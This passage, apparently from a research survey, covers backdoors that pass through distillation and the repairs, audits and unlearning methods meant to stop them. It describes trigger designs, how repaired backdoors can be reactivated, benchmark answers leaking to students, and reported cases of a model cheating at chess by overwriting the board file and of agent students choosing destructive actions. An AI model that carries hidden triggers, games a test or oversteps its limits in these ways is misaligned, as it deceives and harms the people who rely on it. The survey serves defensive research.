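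The attacker put triggers on 10% of the training images. On a set of photographs from ten classes, the backdoored model still grouped 88.4% of clean images correctly, but only 73.3% of triggered ones. A model without a backdoor grouped 89.0% of triggered images correctly, so the triggers alone had little effect on accuracy.

To repair the backdoored model, Zhou and colleagues made it the student of a teacher trained without poisoned images. It learned to match the teacher's groupings on hand-checked clean images, which made up about 10% of the dataset. After 50 passes, accuracy on triggered images had risen to 85.8%, recovering about four-fifths of the loss caused by the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues call this mitigation, not a complete solution.

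Even that may be optimistic, because they report the repair only for the dataset on which the attack did the least damage. On STL-10, another ten-class set, the same share of poisoned images had reduced accuracy on triggered images to 10.4%, no better than guessing. The results also don't show how the repair affected accuracy on clean images, or what further training without a teacher would have achieved.

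A more basic problem is that a developer who already has a good clean model can use it and discard the suspect one. Repair by distillation makes most sense when the clean teacher is worse than the suspect model in some important way, such as when the teacher is a small BERT and the suspect model is Llama 3, or when the teacher is an image classifier trained on only 5% of the data.

### Older repairs on full-size photographs

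Most image results so far come from small pictures and small networks. Lee and colleagues tested five repairs on ImageNet classifiers. Two need no data, and the other three were given 1% of the training images, about 13 per class. That amount follows BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for comparing attacks and defences.

Besides fine-tuning and fine-pruning, they tested three newer methods:

- **SAU** searches for small changes to clean images that produce errors like those of a backdoor, then trains the model to resist them.
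- **CLP** deletes the channels whose outputs are most sensitive to changes in their inputs. It needs no images.
- **OTBR** merges the model with a pruned copy of itself. It needs no images either.

The first four rows are the ordinary backdoors from earlier. The others are Lee and colleagues' backdoors, which use a patch or a coarse structure that many clean photographs already contain. All had an ASR of at least 97% before repair.

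| Backdoor and model | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | SAU | CLP | OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ResNet50 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Blend, ResNet50 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 65.2% | 87.9% | 99.1% |
| Refool, ResNet50 | 92.3% | 48.5% | 37.1% | 87.2% | 98.4% |
| WaNet, ResNet50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 90.8% |
| Patch, ResNet50 | 35.2% | 43.6% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Frequency, ResNet50 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
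| Patch, ResNet18 | 21.6% | 50.8% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 96.2% |
| Frequency, ResNet18 | 3.0% | 97.3% | 65.7% | 97.0% | 96.4% |

None of the five repairs removed every backdoor, and the frequency backdoor in ResNet50 survived them all. Even Blend, an attack from 2017, worked on most triggered images after every repair.

Some repairs that weakened or removed a backdoor also greatly reduced clean accuracy. Fine-tuning removed BadNets from ResNet50, but clean accuracy fell from 76.5% to 52.5%. It also removed most of the frequency backdoor from ResNet18, where accuracy fell from 68.2% to 54.7%. Lee and colleagues expect such losses with the frequency backdoor, because a repair that suppresses its pattern also suppresses features that help recognise certain classes.

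Fine-pruning eliminated the BadNets backdoor in this test on ResNet50, but in tests by Li and colleagues the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time after fine-pruning. ResNet50 is much larger than the network they used and has many more channels in its last layer, so the backdoor may have used separate channels that pruning could remove.

The activity of a backdoor's main channels on clean images is a poor predictor of whether fine-pruning will work. For BadNets and Blend, those channels both ranked around the 20th percentile, but fine-pruning erased one backdoor and left the other intact. The patch backdoor's channels were much more active on clean images than the frequency backdoor's, yet fine-pruning weakened the patch backdoor more. The ranking covers only the four most important channels. Backdoors whose triggers spread over the whole image may use many others, which could be why removing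 a few inactive ones has so little effect.

More encouragingly, CLP removed the patch backdoor from both models, and their clean accuracy rose. ResNet18's rise from 67.2% to 70.1% is plausible, because the backdoor had made the model misclassify ordinary photographs that contained the patch, and an unpoisoned ResNet18 scored 69.8%. ResNet50's rise from 73.1% to 78.4% is harder to explain, because an unpoisoned ResNet50 scored only 76.7%.

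CLP may also have had an unfair advantage. Lee and colleagues tried many pruning thresholds and reported the best result that kept clean accuracy acceptable. If they chose that result partly by its ASR, a developer without the trigger couldn't choose a threshold the same way.

They also list neural attention distillation among the repairs but give no results for it, so we still don't know how well the method would work against backdoors hidden in common image patterns.

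### Copying the same models instead

Lee and colleagues also distilled these ResNet50 models into fresh students on clean images, so readers can compare copying with repair on the same backdoors.

| Backdoor in ResNet50 | ASR of a fresh ResNet18 student | ASR after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Blend | 0.1% | 99.5% |
| Refool | 0.8% | 48.5% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Patch | 96.2% | 43.6% |
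| Frequency | 96.7% | 100% |

Distilling the model into a fresh student was clearly better than fine-pruning against Blend and Refool, because the student never has the backdoor in its weights. Fine-pruning did better against the patch backdoor, which reaches students through clean images, but the backdoor still worked on 44% of triggered images after fine-pruning. Neither method worked against the frequency backdoor.

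The comparison favors copying in one respect, because the fresh students trained on the full ImageNet collection for 100 passes, while fine-pruning used only 1% of the images. A developer with the full clean dataset could also run a much longer repair.

### Can a removed backdoor come back?

The ASR measures what a repaired model does now. It doesn't show whether the parts of the backdoor are still inside.

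In a simple model, a backdoor has one weight, $u$, that detects the trigger and another, $v$, that connects the detector to the output. The trigger changes the output by $uv$, so if $u = 5$ and $v = 1$, the change is 5. A repair can reduce this change to zero by setting $v$ to 0 without changing $u$. The repaired model then passes every test that uses the trigger.

Suppose someone trains the model for one step on a triggered input with a target of 5. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv-5)^2$, the gradient on $v$ is $(uv-5)\,u$, so a strong detector makes $v$ change quickly. The table uses a learning rate of 0.02.

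| Model | $u$ | $v$ | Effect of the trigger | Effect after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| Repaired | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

At first, testing with the trigger shows almost no difference between the repaired model and the fresh model. After one step, the repaired model has recovered half of its backdoor, while the fresh model has barely changed.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) studied backdoors in repaired image classifiers and other repaired models. A model with a very low attack success rate after repair could still retain some of the backdoor's features, which an attacker could use to reactivate it. One form of the attack needed only queries to the repaired model. The researchers therefore propose judging a repair by its "post-purification robustness", or how well the repaired model resists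 attempts to reactivate the backdoor.

Leftover backdoor features matter in practice because developers often fine-tune a repaired model again for a new task. Gu and colleagues had already found such features in a poisoned detector that they retrained on Swedish signs.

The ASRs reported for attention distillation, its graph-based successor and the small BERT teacher were all measured right after the repair, so they can't show how much of each backdoor remained. A retraining test could measure this, but running one requires knowing the trigger, which a developer with a downloaded model usually doesn't know.

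## How can a developer distil from a teacher it does not trust?

Because repairs are hard to verify, keeping the backdoor out of a new student may be safer than removing it later. Some precautions change only the student's training data. Others alter the teacher's signal during training and work only if the backdoor has certain properties.

### Precautions that cost little

The developer can write the transfer prompts or take them from a source that the teacher's publisher couldn't influence, so a rare trigger is unlikely to appear in them. Keeping the prompts unpublished also helps against triggers made of common words, because these work less well when the attacker guesses the dataset wrong.

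A developer can also train on the teacher's text and ignore its probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues found that refusal backdoors hardly passed through text when the trigger was absent from the prompts. Knowledge from benchmark data did pass to students through text, and even through lists of numbers, so a student may still learn useful knowledge without the probabilities. But Fu and colleagues found that training on text offers little protection if even a few of the prompts contain the trigger.

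Choosing a student with a different base model prevents most subliminal learning, but it doesn't reliably stop backdoors triggered by combinations of common words.

### Rejecting suspicious artificial images

Hong and colleagues designed a defence, anti-backdoor data-free distillation, for developers who have an image classifier but none of its training data. It tries to keep trigger-like images out of the transfer data, then corrects the student in case some got through.

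The first part assumes that a trigger strongly activates a few channels, while an ordinary image relies on many. The developer copies the teacher and randomly reorders the channels in the copy's last few layers. This usually ruins the prediction for an ordinary image but often leaves the prediction for a triggered one unchanged. With $T$ for the teacher and $\tilde T$ for the shuffled copy, each image gets a score:

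$$s(x) = \ln \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde T(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

A low score is suspicious because it means that shuffling made little difference. The table shows the probabilities of "stop" and "speed limit" for two hypothetical images.

| Image | Teacher | Shuffled copy | KL divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.4 |
| With the trigger | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.02 | −3.9 |

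In one test by Hong and colleagues, a randomly chosen triggered image scored lower than a randomly chosen clean one 98.4% of the time.

If a generator makes the images, the defence rewards the generator for moving away from images that keep their label after shuffling. If the images already exist, as with patches cut from a photograph, the defence gives the suspicious ones less weight in the student's loss.

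Some random shuffles don't separate the two kinds of image, and the developer has no triggered images to test them on. Hong and colleagues therefore score a batch of artificial images and check whether unusually many score very low. They accept a shuffle if over 2% of the images score more than three standard deviations below the average. After eight failed attempts, they rely on the second part alone.

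The second part comes late in training. It searches for a single small pattern $\delta$ that changes the student's answers as much as possible when added to many images, and trains the student's weights $\theta$ to ignore it:

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x_i)\,\|\,S(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

If the student has learned a trigger, the search may find something similar to it.

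Shuffling and the correction work against different backdoors. In a test without the check on shuffles, shuffling alone cut the ASR of the BadNets grid pattern from 87.8% to 0.3%, while the correction alone left it at 76.2%. Against the watermark trigger, the ASR was 57.0% with shuffling alone, 44.1% with the correction alone, and 22.5% with both.

The table averages the results for all ten backdoors from Hong and colleagues' earlier tests, using ZSKT as the data-free method.

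| Distillation | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data-free, no defence | 48.3% | 78.3% |
| Data-free, with the defence | 11.1% | 72.0% |
| Ordinary, on 10,000 clean images | 4.7% | 75.8% |

Ordinary distillation on clean images was better on both measures, so the defence is mainly useful when no real images are available.

The defence lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points, regardless of how well the attack worked without it. The largest loss, 11.3 points, was in a student whose attack success rate (ASR) was only 0.3% without the defence. With a 40-layer teacher, the defence lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 76.9%, while the grid pattern's ASR rose from 4.6% to 10.7%.

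A backdoor that shares channels with normal classification could pass the shuffling test, because shuffling would disrupt triggered images too. The correction step searches for a single pattern that it can add to every image. WaNet's trigger is a slight warp and INK's is high contrast, so neither is such a pattern.

### Smoothing the teacher's internal features

Chen and colleagues developed RobustKD for feature-based distillation. It builds on their finding that activations vary more in backdoored models than in normal ones. The developer needs some clean, labelled images and takes three steps:

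1. Run the images through the teacher and average the activations at each layer. These averages are the starting point for a set of corrections, called a mask.
2. Add the mask to the teacher's activations and adjust it until they vary less, while the teacher still classifies the images correctly.
3. Train the student to match the corrected activations.

With $F$ for the original activations, $p$ for the mask and $m$ for its strength, the corrected activations and the loss for the second step are:

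$$F' = F + m\,p, \qquad L = L_{\text{CE}} + \mathrm{Var}(F')$$

Suppose a layer has activations of 1, 1, 1 and 9. Their average is 3 and their variance is 12. Correcting the last one by −4 gives 1, 1, 1 and 5, with a variance of 3. Making all four equal would reduce the variance to zero but also erase what the teacher needs to recognise the image. The cross-entropy term, $L_{\text{CE}}$, discourages that loss of information.

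Chen and colleagues tested RobustKD against CKD and LBA, the two feature-based backdoors that had mostly survived distillation in their experiments. Across four image datasets, RobustKD cut the ASR from 53–96% to 3–11% for CKD and from 49–80% to 1–8% for LBA.

Chen and colleagues also tested two students that were smaller versions of the teacher's architecture. CKD still worked on 13.3% and 10.9% of triggered images, whereas LBA worked on only 1.6% and 3.6%. They suggest that a student copies more of the backdoor when its structure resembles the teacher's. The evidence for this is weak, because the pattern appears in only one of the two attacks, and CKD also kept an ASR of 10.5% in one student with a different architecture. Even an ASR of 10% shows that some of the backdoor survived, because a trigger that did nothing would have an ASR of about 0.2% on a CIFAR-100 classifier with 80% accuracy.

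RobustKD lowered clean accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, and by 6 in the worst case.

An attacker who knows about the defence can train the teacher to keep its activations from varying too much. When Chen and colleagues tried this with CKD, attack success rates on the students were between 12.9% and 19.4%, so the defence still removed most of the backdoor. They also acknowledge that RobustKD's good results don't extend to distillation from output probabilities, so a backdoor that reaches the student that way could avoid the defence.

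The published procedure chooses the mask's strength partly by measuring the ASR, which requires knowing the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to use a standard setting. That may be acceptable, since the defence still removed at least 70% of the backdoor in tests at other strengths.

### Comparing two wordings of a prompt

Fu and colleagues designed difference gated distillation for on-policy distillation of language models. It assumes that the trigger is a rare word, so it replaces rare words in the prompt with synonyms. If this sharply changes the teacher's probabilities, one of those words may be a trigger, and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the reworded prompt instead.

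1. Find the uncommon words in a prompt and replace them with synonyms, with help from a language model. Check that the meaning hasn't changed.
2. Let the student answer the original prompt.
3. At each position $k$ in the answer, compute the teacher's probabilities for the next token twice, once with the original prompt ($q_k$) and once with the reworded one ($q_k^R$).
4. Measure how far apart the two distributions are, and choose between them.

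The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with their average, $M_k = (q_k + q_k^R)/2$:

$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,M_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_k^R\,\|\,M_k)$$

The gate then selects the distribution $\tilde q_k$ from which the student learns:

$$\tilde q_k = \begin{cases} q_k^R & \text{if } s_k > \tau \\ q_k & \text{if } s_k \le \tau \end{cases}$$

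Fu and colleagues recommend a threshold $\tau$ of 0.0025. Suppose the trigger is "procure", the reworded prompt uses "order" instead, and each position has only two possible tokens. The table shows two positions in an answer.

| Possible tokens | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | $s_k$ | Student learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry", "Sure" | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.43 | Reworded prompt |
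| "You", "The" | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.0002 | Original prompt |

At the first position, the student learns to refuse even though its prompt contains the trigger. At the second position, the difference is too small to matter.

Fu and colleagues compared their method with four older defences, including ONION, which deletes words that make a text improbable, and fine-mixing, which combines a suspect model's weights with those of a clean one. They used the same models, target behaviour and 2% trigger exposure as in their comparison of distillation methods.

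| Defence | ASR | FTR | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 |
| Difference gated distillation | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 |
| ONION | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.2 |
| Fine-mixing | 40.8% | 23.3% | 17.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 50.8% | 25.0% | 25.8 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.0% | 31.7% | 23.3 |

ONION reduced the trigger's effect as well as difference gated distillation did, judging by the gap between ASR and FTR. But the ONION student answered 21.7% of harmful requests without the trigger, compared with 5.0% for the gated student. Difference gated distillation therefore produced the safest student overall.

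Its cost depends on the threshold. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU is the set of exam questions from earlier.

| Threshold $\tau$ | ASR | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.005 | 24.2% | 73.1% | 61.7% |
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 78.1% | 64.3% |

The recommended threshold lowers the student's scores by about 7 points on IFEval and 4 on MMLU compared with the loosest threshold. The full loss from the defence is probably larger, because even at the loosest threshold it replaces some of the teacher's probabilities. Fu and colleagues give no scores for an undefended student, so the full loss can't be calculated. Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied too much between runs to show a trend.

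The recommended threshold is strict. When two tokens are about equally likely, a shift of just over 7 percentage points exceeds it. A harmless change of wording can easily cause such a shift, so the student probably also loses some legitimate information.

The test also suited the defence, because the attack used the rare words that the defence looks for, and an editor could replace them without changing the request. De Muri and colleagues' triggers would probably escape the defence because they consist of common words. A trigger that depends on meaning, such as any mention of OpenAI, should survive rewording because the reworded prompt has the same topic. Nonsense strings such as "tq" have no synonyms, so the developer would have to delete them.

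### Auditing the student

All three defences left some backdoors partly working, and a developer may not notice when a precaution fails, so the student needs its own tests. *Inherited or Learned?* recommends comparing teacher and student on the same inputs, because an input can trigger a backdoor in one but not the other. Testing only the teacher would also miss a backdoor that the student learned from poisoned data or from a teacher designed to pass inspection.

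For each suspected trigger, an audit based on those experiments would have these steps:

1. **Add controls.** Test each prompt with the suspected trigger, with several unrelated strings of the same length, and with nothing added. Choose the control strings before seeing any results.
2. **Move the trigger.** Put it at the end of the prompt and at various places inside it, since some students respond in only one position.
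3. **Sample several answers.** A backdoor that works only some of the time is easy to miss in a single answer.
4. **Judge the meaning.** Count exact matches with the target behaviour, then have a person or another model look for the same behaviour in different words. A student can learn to refuse without copying the teacher's exact sentence, and exact matching alone would miss that.
5. **Train a comparison student.** Use the same prompts, but with answers that don't come from the suspect teacher.

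This takes a fair amount of computation. The experimenters sampled 7,680 answers per model, so testing a teacher, a student and a comparison student for one trigger in one position would take about 23,000 answers.

The comparison student helps to locate the source of a backdoor if the developer trains it on the dataset's original answers. If it responds to the trigger but not to the controls, the dataset is probably poisoned, and replacing the teacher won't help. If only the distilled student responds this way, the teacher is the more likely source.

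However, a negative result doesn't show that the dataset is safe. Some models learn a backdoor from poisoned examples that don't affect others this way, so another student trained on the same data might acquire a backdoor even if the comparison student didn't.

### Looking for an unknown behaviour

An audit of this kind can only test triggers that the developer has thought of. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) use distillation to expose a hidden bias without knowing its subject. Their suspect models prefer owls when asked about animals, or Fanta when asked about drinks, but seem normal on other topics.

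The method requires the suspect model's output probabilities and the original model it was trained from. The developer freezes the original model and adds a cartridge, a small set of trainable values that acts like extra text before every prompt. The developer then trains the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts to make the original model's probabilities match the suspect's.

A cartridge is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly copies the strongest consistent one. Suppose the bias adds 3 to the log-probability of "owl" on an ordinary prompt, while many smaller changes from training subtract a total of 2.5. The suspect model then raises the log-probability by only 0.5, which is hard to notice. If the cartridge learns the bias but not the smaller changes, it raises the log-probability by 3, six times as much.

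The developer then has an automated auditor question the combined model. The table shows how often one such auditor, Petri, identified the bias, usually out of 30 sessions. For comparison, Talaei and colleagues also distilled the suspect into LoRA additions and into a full model. In the "indirect" rows, the prompt used to create the bias described the owl or Fanta without naming it.

| Suspect model and bias | Before | Cartridge | LoRA | Full model |
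|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, owls | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Llama, Fanta | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Llama, owls, indirect | 20% | 100% | 27% | 27% |
| Llama, Fanta, indirect | 30% | 100% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3, owls | 12% | 40% | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen3, Fanta | 8% | 47% | 7% | 3% |

The cartridge made every bias easier to find, but the biases were mostly as hard to find in the larger students as in the suspect. The larger students had still learned them, since they usually expressed the preference about as often when asked directly. The method also worked after further training on mathematics, and Petri found the owl preference in 28 of 30 sessions.

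The effect depends on the cartridge's size, as the theory predicts. In tests with cartridges equivalent to 4 to 64 tokens, it was strongest at 16. Talaei and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and using the strongest result. This raises the chance of a false alarm, so a developer should run the same search on a model known to be clean.

The experiments favoured the cartridge in one respect, because Talaei and colleagues created the biases by training a model to behave as if a hidden instruction came before each prompt, and a cartridge acts in much the same way. They also instructed Petri to look for preferences, since it normally looks for harmful behaviour such as deception.

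They expect the method to be weaker against backdoors, because a trigger may cause many small, scattered changes in the model instead of one consistent shift. A well-hidden backdoor also leaves little trace on ordinary prompts, so the cartridge might have nothing to amplify. A developer could still run the test on a distilled student, since they have both the student's starting weights and its final probabilities. The test would be more likely to reveal a general preference picked up from the teacher than a rule that needs a rare trigger.

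## Does distillation remove other hidden behaviours or pass them on?

Many hidden properties don't need a trigger. For example, a model may retain dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to suppress, or it may have memorised the answers to a test. In experiments, fresh students did not learn suppressed abilities, but other students learned test knowledge and a tendency to cheat from data unrelated to either.

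### Removing a suppressed ability

Developers use unlearning methods to remove abilities or knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. These methods fine-tune the model until it no longer shows what was targeted, but a few more steps of fine-tuning can usually restore it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether distillation makes the removal last.

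They began with a model of 100 million parameters trained on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. A second model, the oracle, was trained only on the English half. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They also gave the same training to a model with random starting weights.

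Finally, they tried to teach all three models Korean with 500 steps of fine-tuning, repeating this at ten learning rates and using whichever worked best for the attacker. The formerly bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, while the fresh model was about as slow as the oracle. A test with larger models, meant to remove multiplication and division, gave the same result.

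Both students were trained to copy the same teacher on the same data, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The bilingual model had stopped showing its Korean ability but still had most of what that ability requires, much like a repaired model that keeps its trigger detector.

In practice, a developer has no oracle, because building one means removing all the unwanted text from the pretraining data and training again. Lee, Foote and colleagues replaced it with a suppressed model:

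1. Suppress the ability in the original model with an ordinary unlearning method. One such method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when the text is Korean, while preserving its English.
2. Distil the suppressed model into a fresh student, using its probabilities on unlabelled text in both languages.

In tests with three unlearning methods, the distilled students resisted relearning much better than their suppressed teachers, and some resisted it almost as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

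The student doesn't learn Korean because the suppressed teacher's outputs don't reveal that ability, just as they wouldn't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the transfer data. This holds even if the transfer data includes Korean text, because the teacher's probabilities on it contain almost no information about Korean. A backdoored teacher, by contrast, still follows its hidden rule whenever the trigger appears.

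The method therefore depends on how well the first step works. In the arithmetic test, an unlearning method called RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, but only 62% on addition and subtraction. MaxEnt left it with 1.3% and 80%. Distillation increased resistance to relearning in both cases, but by less for RMU.

### Damaging the model instead of starting again

Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tested a cheaper version called UNDO. It starts the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model and uses distillation to repair the damage. With $\theta$ for the suppressed model's weights and $N$ for random ones, the student starts from:

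$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to erase, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. Pang and colleagues also mixed old weights with random ones to repair image classifiers.

The two-weight model from earlier shows why partial damage helps. A suppressed ability has a strong detector, $u = 5$, but no connection to the output, $v = 0$. With $\beta = 0$, the damage multiplies $u$ by $1-\alpha$. Distillation doesn't rebuild $u$, because the student already matches the teacher when the ability has no effect. The table shows how much of the original effect of 5 returns after one step of relearning at the same learning rate of 0.02.

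| $\alpha$ | $u$ after the damage | Effect after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |

In a real network, the damage also affects useful abilities, so a larger $\alpha$ requires more distillation to restore them. In the language experiments, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the compute used, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. The arithmetic experiments needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

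These results come from models with 100 million to 300 million parameters. A more realistic test used Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and a benchmark of knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. UNDO again slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between safety and usefulness. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since their distillation data was only 0.015% the size of the original pretraining corpus.

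A developer can't use the same procedure against an unknown backdoor, because the unlearning step requires examples of the behaviour to suppress. But the relearning tests suggest that a fresh student has no dormant copy of an ability its teacher never displayed. Most of the backdoor experiments didn't test for dormant copies, because they measured only whether the trigger still worked.

### Test answers that pass through other questions

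Benchmark knowledge behaves very differently. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained teachers on the questions and answers of GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. They then distilled these teachers using training questions from other exams, so the students never saw GPQA.

The most striking student was a two-layer BERT. Without a contaminated teacher, it scored 25.8%, no better than guessing. The table shows its scores after distillation from a two-layer teacher that had memorised GPQA.

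| Transfer data | GPQA score |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 73.9% |
| Reading comprehension questions | 69.2% |
| Medical questions, with random characters as answer options | 56.6% |
| Medical questions, with four identical answer options | 50.0% |

OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models, scored 77.3%. The last row is the strangest, because a question with four identical options has no correct answer to learn. The teacher's scores must have contained some other information about what the teacher had memorised.

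The leak also persisted. With a weight of only 0.1 on the teacher's term in the loss, the student still scored 48.5%. When each student became the teacher of the next and the students learned only from their teachers, accuracy was still 72.2% after five rounds. With a weight of 0.6, it fell from 70.7% to 54.0%, as the true labels of the medical questions gradually displaced the memorised knowledge.

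The size of the effect depended heavily on the models. A two-layer student scored 59.4% when its teacher was the full 12-layer BERT and 73.9% when its teacher also had two layers. Similar starting weights may therefore have helped, as they do in subliminal learning. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student reached only 39.4%, although its teacher scored 100%.

### Smaller gains in newer language models

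Mansurov and colleagues repeated the idea in the 2026 study that also tested refusal backdoors. They fine-tuned teachers on GPQA's main set and tested the students on its Diamond subset. The students trained on number lists or on answers to Dolly's general questions, with these results:

| Student | Original model | Number lists, text | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 29.8% |
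| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3% | 29.8% | 31.3% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-4B | 29.29% | 31.3% | 35.86% | 35.86% |
| Gemma-2B | 25.3% | 29.3% | 29.8% | 28.8% |

The largest gain, for Gemma-4B, is 6.57 points. The Diamond subset has 198 questions, so this student answered 13 more correctly than the original model did. The gains from number lists in the table amount to four to eight questions. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and most results come from a single training run. The consistency of the gains is more persuasive than their size, since 15 of 16 combinations of student and method improved, counting one method the table omits.

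Some of the improvement may come from extra training of any kind. To check this, Mansurov and colleagues distilled Qwen3-0.6B from a teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. They also used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The table covers the students that trained on text.

| Benchmark | Transfer data | Clean teacher | Benchmark teacher | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
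| GPQA | Number lists | 28.28% | 29.80% | 1.52 |
| GPQA | Dolly | 26.26% | 31.31% | 5.05 |
| ARC-Challenge | Number lists | 47.44% | 56.31% | 8.87 |
| ARC-Challenge | Dolly | 49.23% | 57.25% | 8.02 |

Number lists from a clean teacher produced more than half of the gain on GPQA, and the remaining difference is three questions. Gemma-4B had no such control, so we don't know how much of its 6.57-point gain came from the teacher's benchmark knowledge.

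The ARC result is much stronger, because the difference of 8.87 points amounts to about 104 of the test's 1,172 questions. But the ARC teacher had trained on separate practice questions, so its student acquired a skill rather than leaked answers. Part of that skill may be handling multiple-choice questions. Repeating the experiment with a teacher trained on an unrelated multiple-choice test would show how much.

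The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC, and five of their eight scores fell slightly. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Gemma-4B had little room to improve because it already scored 89.4%. Its teacher scored slightly less, 88.6%, so there was no improvement to pass on. That doesn't explain the results for Gemma-2B, which started at 77.8%, well below its teacher.

### A tendency to cheat at chess

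Dubiński and colleagues tested a behaviour closer to real misconduct. In the ctfish benchmark, a model plays chess against a program so strong that the model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the file that stores the board. They added a steering vector to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model and tuned the vector until the model tried to cheat in nearly every game, and the steered model won 90.6% of its games.

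This teacher continued 100,000 lists of numbers, and three students from the same base model learned to match its probabilities on those lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2% of games, while the original model tried to cheat in 10.9%. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered with random vectors of the same strength, cheated in at most 7.3%, so number lists alone or general disruption to the teacher probably did not cause the cheating.

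Each student played only 64 games, but their rates of 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% are all far above the original model's. The students were trained with LoRA on all layers, so the result didn't depend on the unusual attention-only setting that helped the French-name backdoor transfer.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes similar results for models that carry out tasks with software tools. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 points in one setting. In another, where the model's commands were executed, it was 20.0 points above a control, with large differences between training runs. Filtering the data for keywords didn't prevent the transfer. The students became more likely to choose destructive actions when their instructions were ambiguous, but mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions.

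### Broad and conditional properties

Mansurov and colleagues propose that benchmark knowledge passes to the student more easily than a backdoor because the knowledge slightly changes the teacher's probabilities at many positions in many texts.

We can express this as the average difference between the teacher's probabilities $q_k$ and the original model's $q_k^0$ over the $N$ positions in the transfer data:

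$$\bar D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_k\,\|\,q_k^0\big)$$

If $\bar D$ is zero, the student can't distinguish the altered teacher from the original. Three hypothetical cases show how breadth and strength combine:

| Property | Share of positions affected | Change at each | $\bar D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad tendency | 10% | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Backdoor, no triggers in the data | 0% | 2 | 0 |
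| Backdoor, a few triggers in the data | 0.1% | 2 | 0.002 |

This fits much of the evidence, including the effect of adding a few triggered prompts. It also agrees with *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of general misalignment. In that study, the teacher determined which tasks the student misbehaved on most, and the transfer data determined how much of the misbehaviour passed on.

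The French-name backdoor is harder to explain, because it is clearly conditional and was still passed on through number lists. Training the backdoor into the teacher must have changed the teacher's probabilities on numbers, and the experimenters selected the lists where that change was large. A rule that changes visible behaviour only narrowly can therefore still change the teacher's probabilities broadly.

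In the chess result, the teacher cheated because of a steering vector that also acted while it wrote numbers, even though cheating at chess sounds like a narrow habit. A teacher that had learned to cheat through ordinary training might leave a weaker trace in its number lists.

Whether a property passes to the student also depends on how precisely the student must learn it. When Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to imitate a small random neural network, they measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the model predicts. The teacher scored 0.92, and a student trained on its probabilities for unrelated text scored 0.38, above the 0.27 of a simple linear formula. A student trained on the text alone learned the answer format but not the calculation. It scored 0.00, yet all its answers had the correct format of four whole numbers, compared with 0.1%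 of the original model's.

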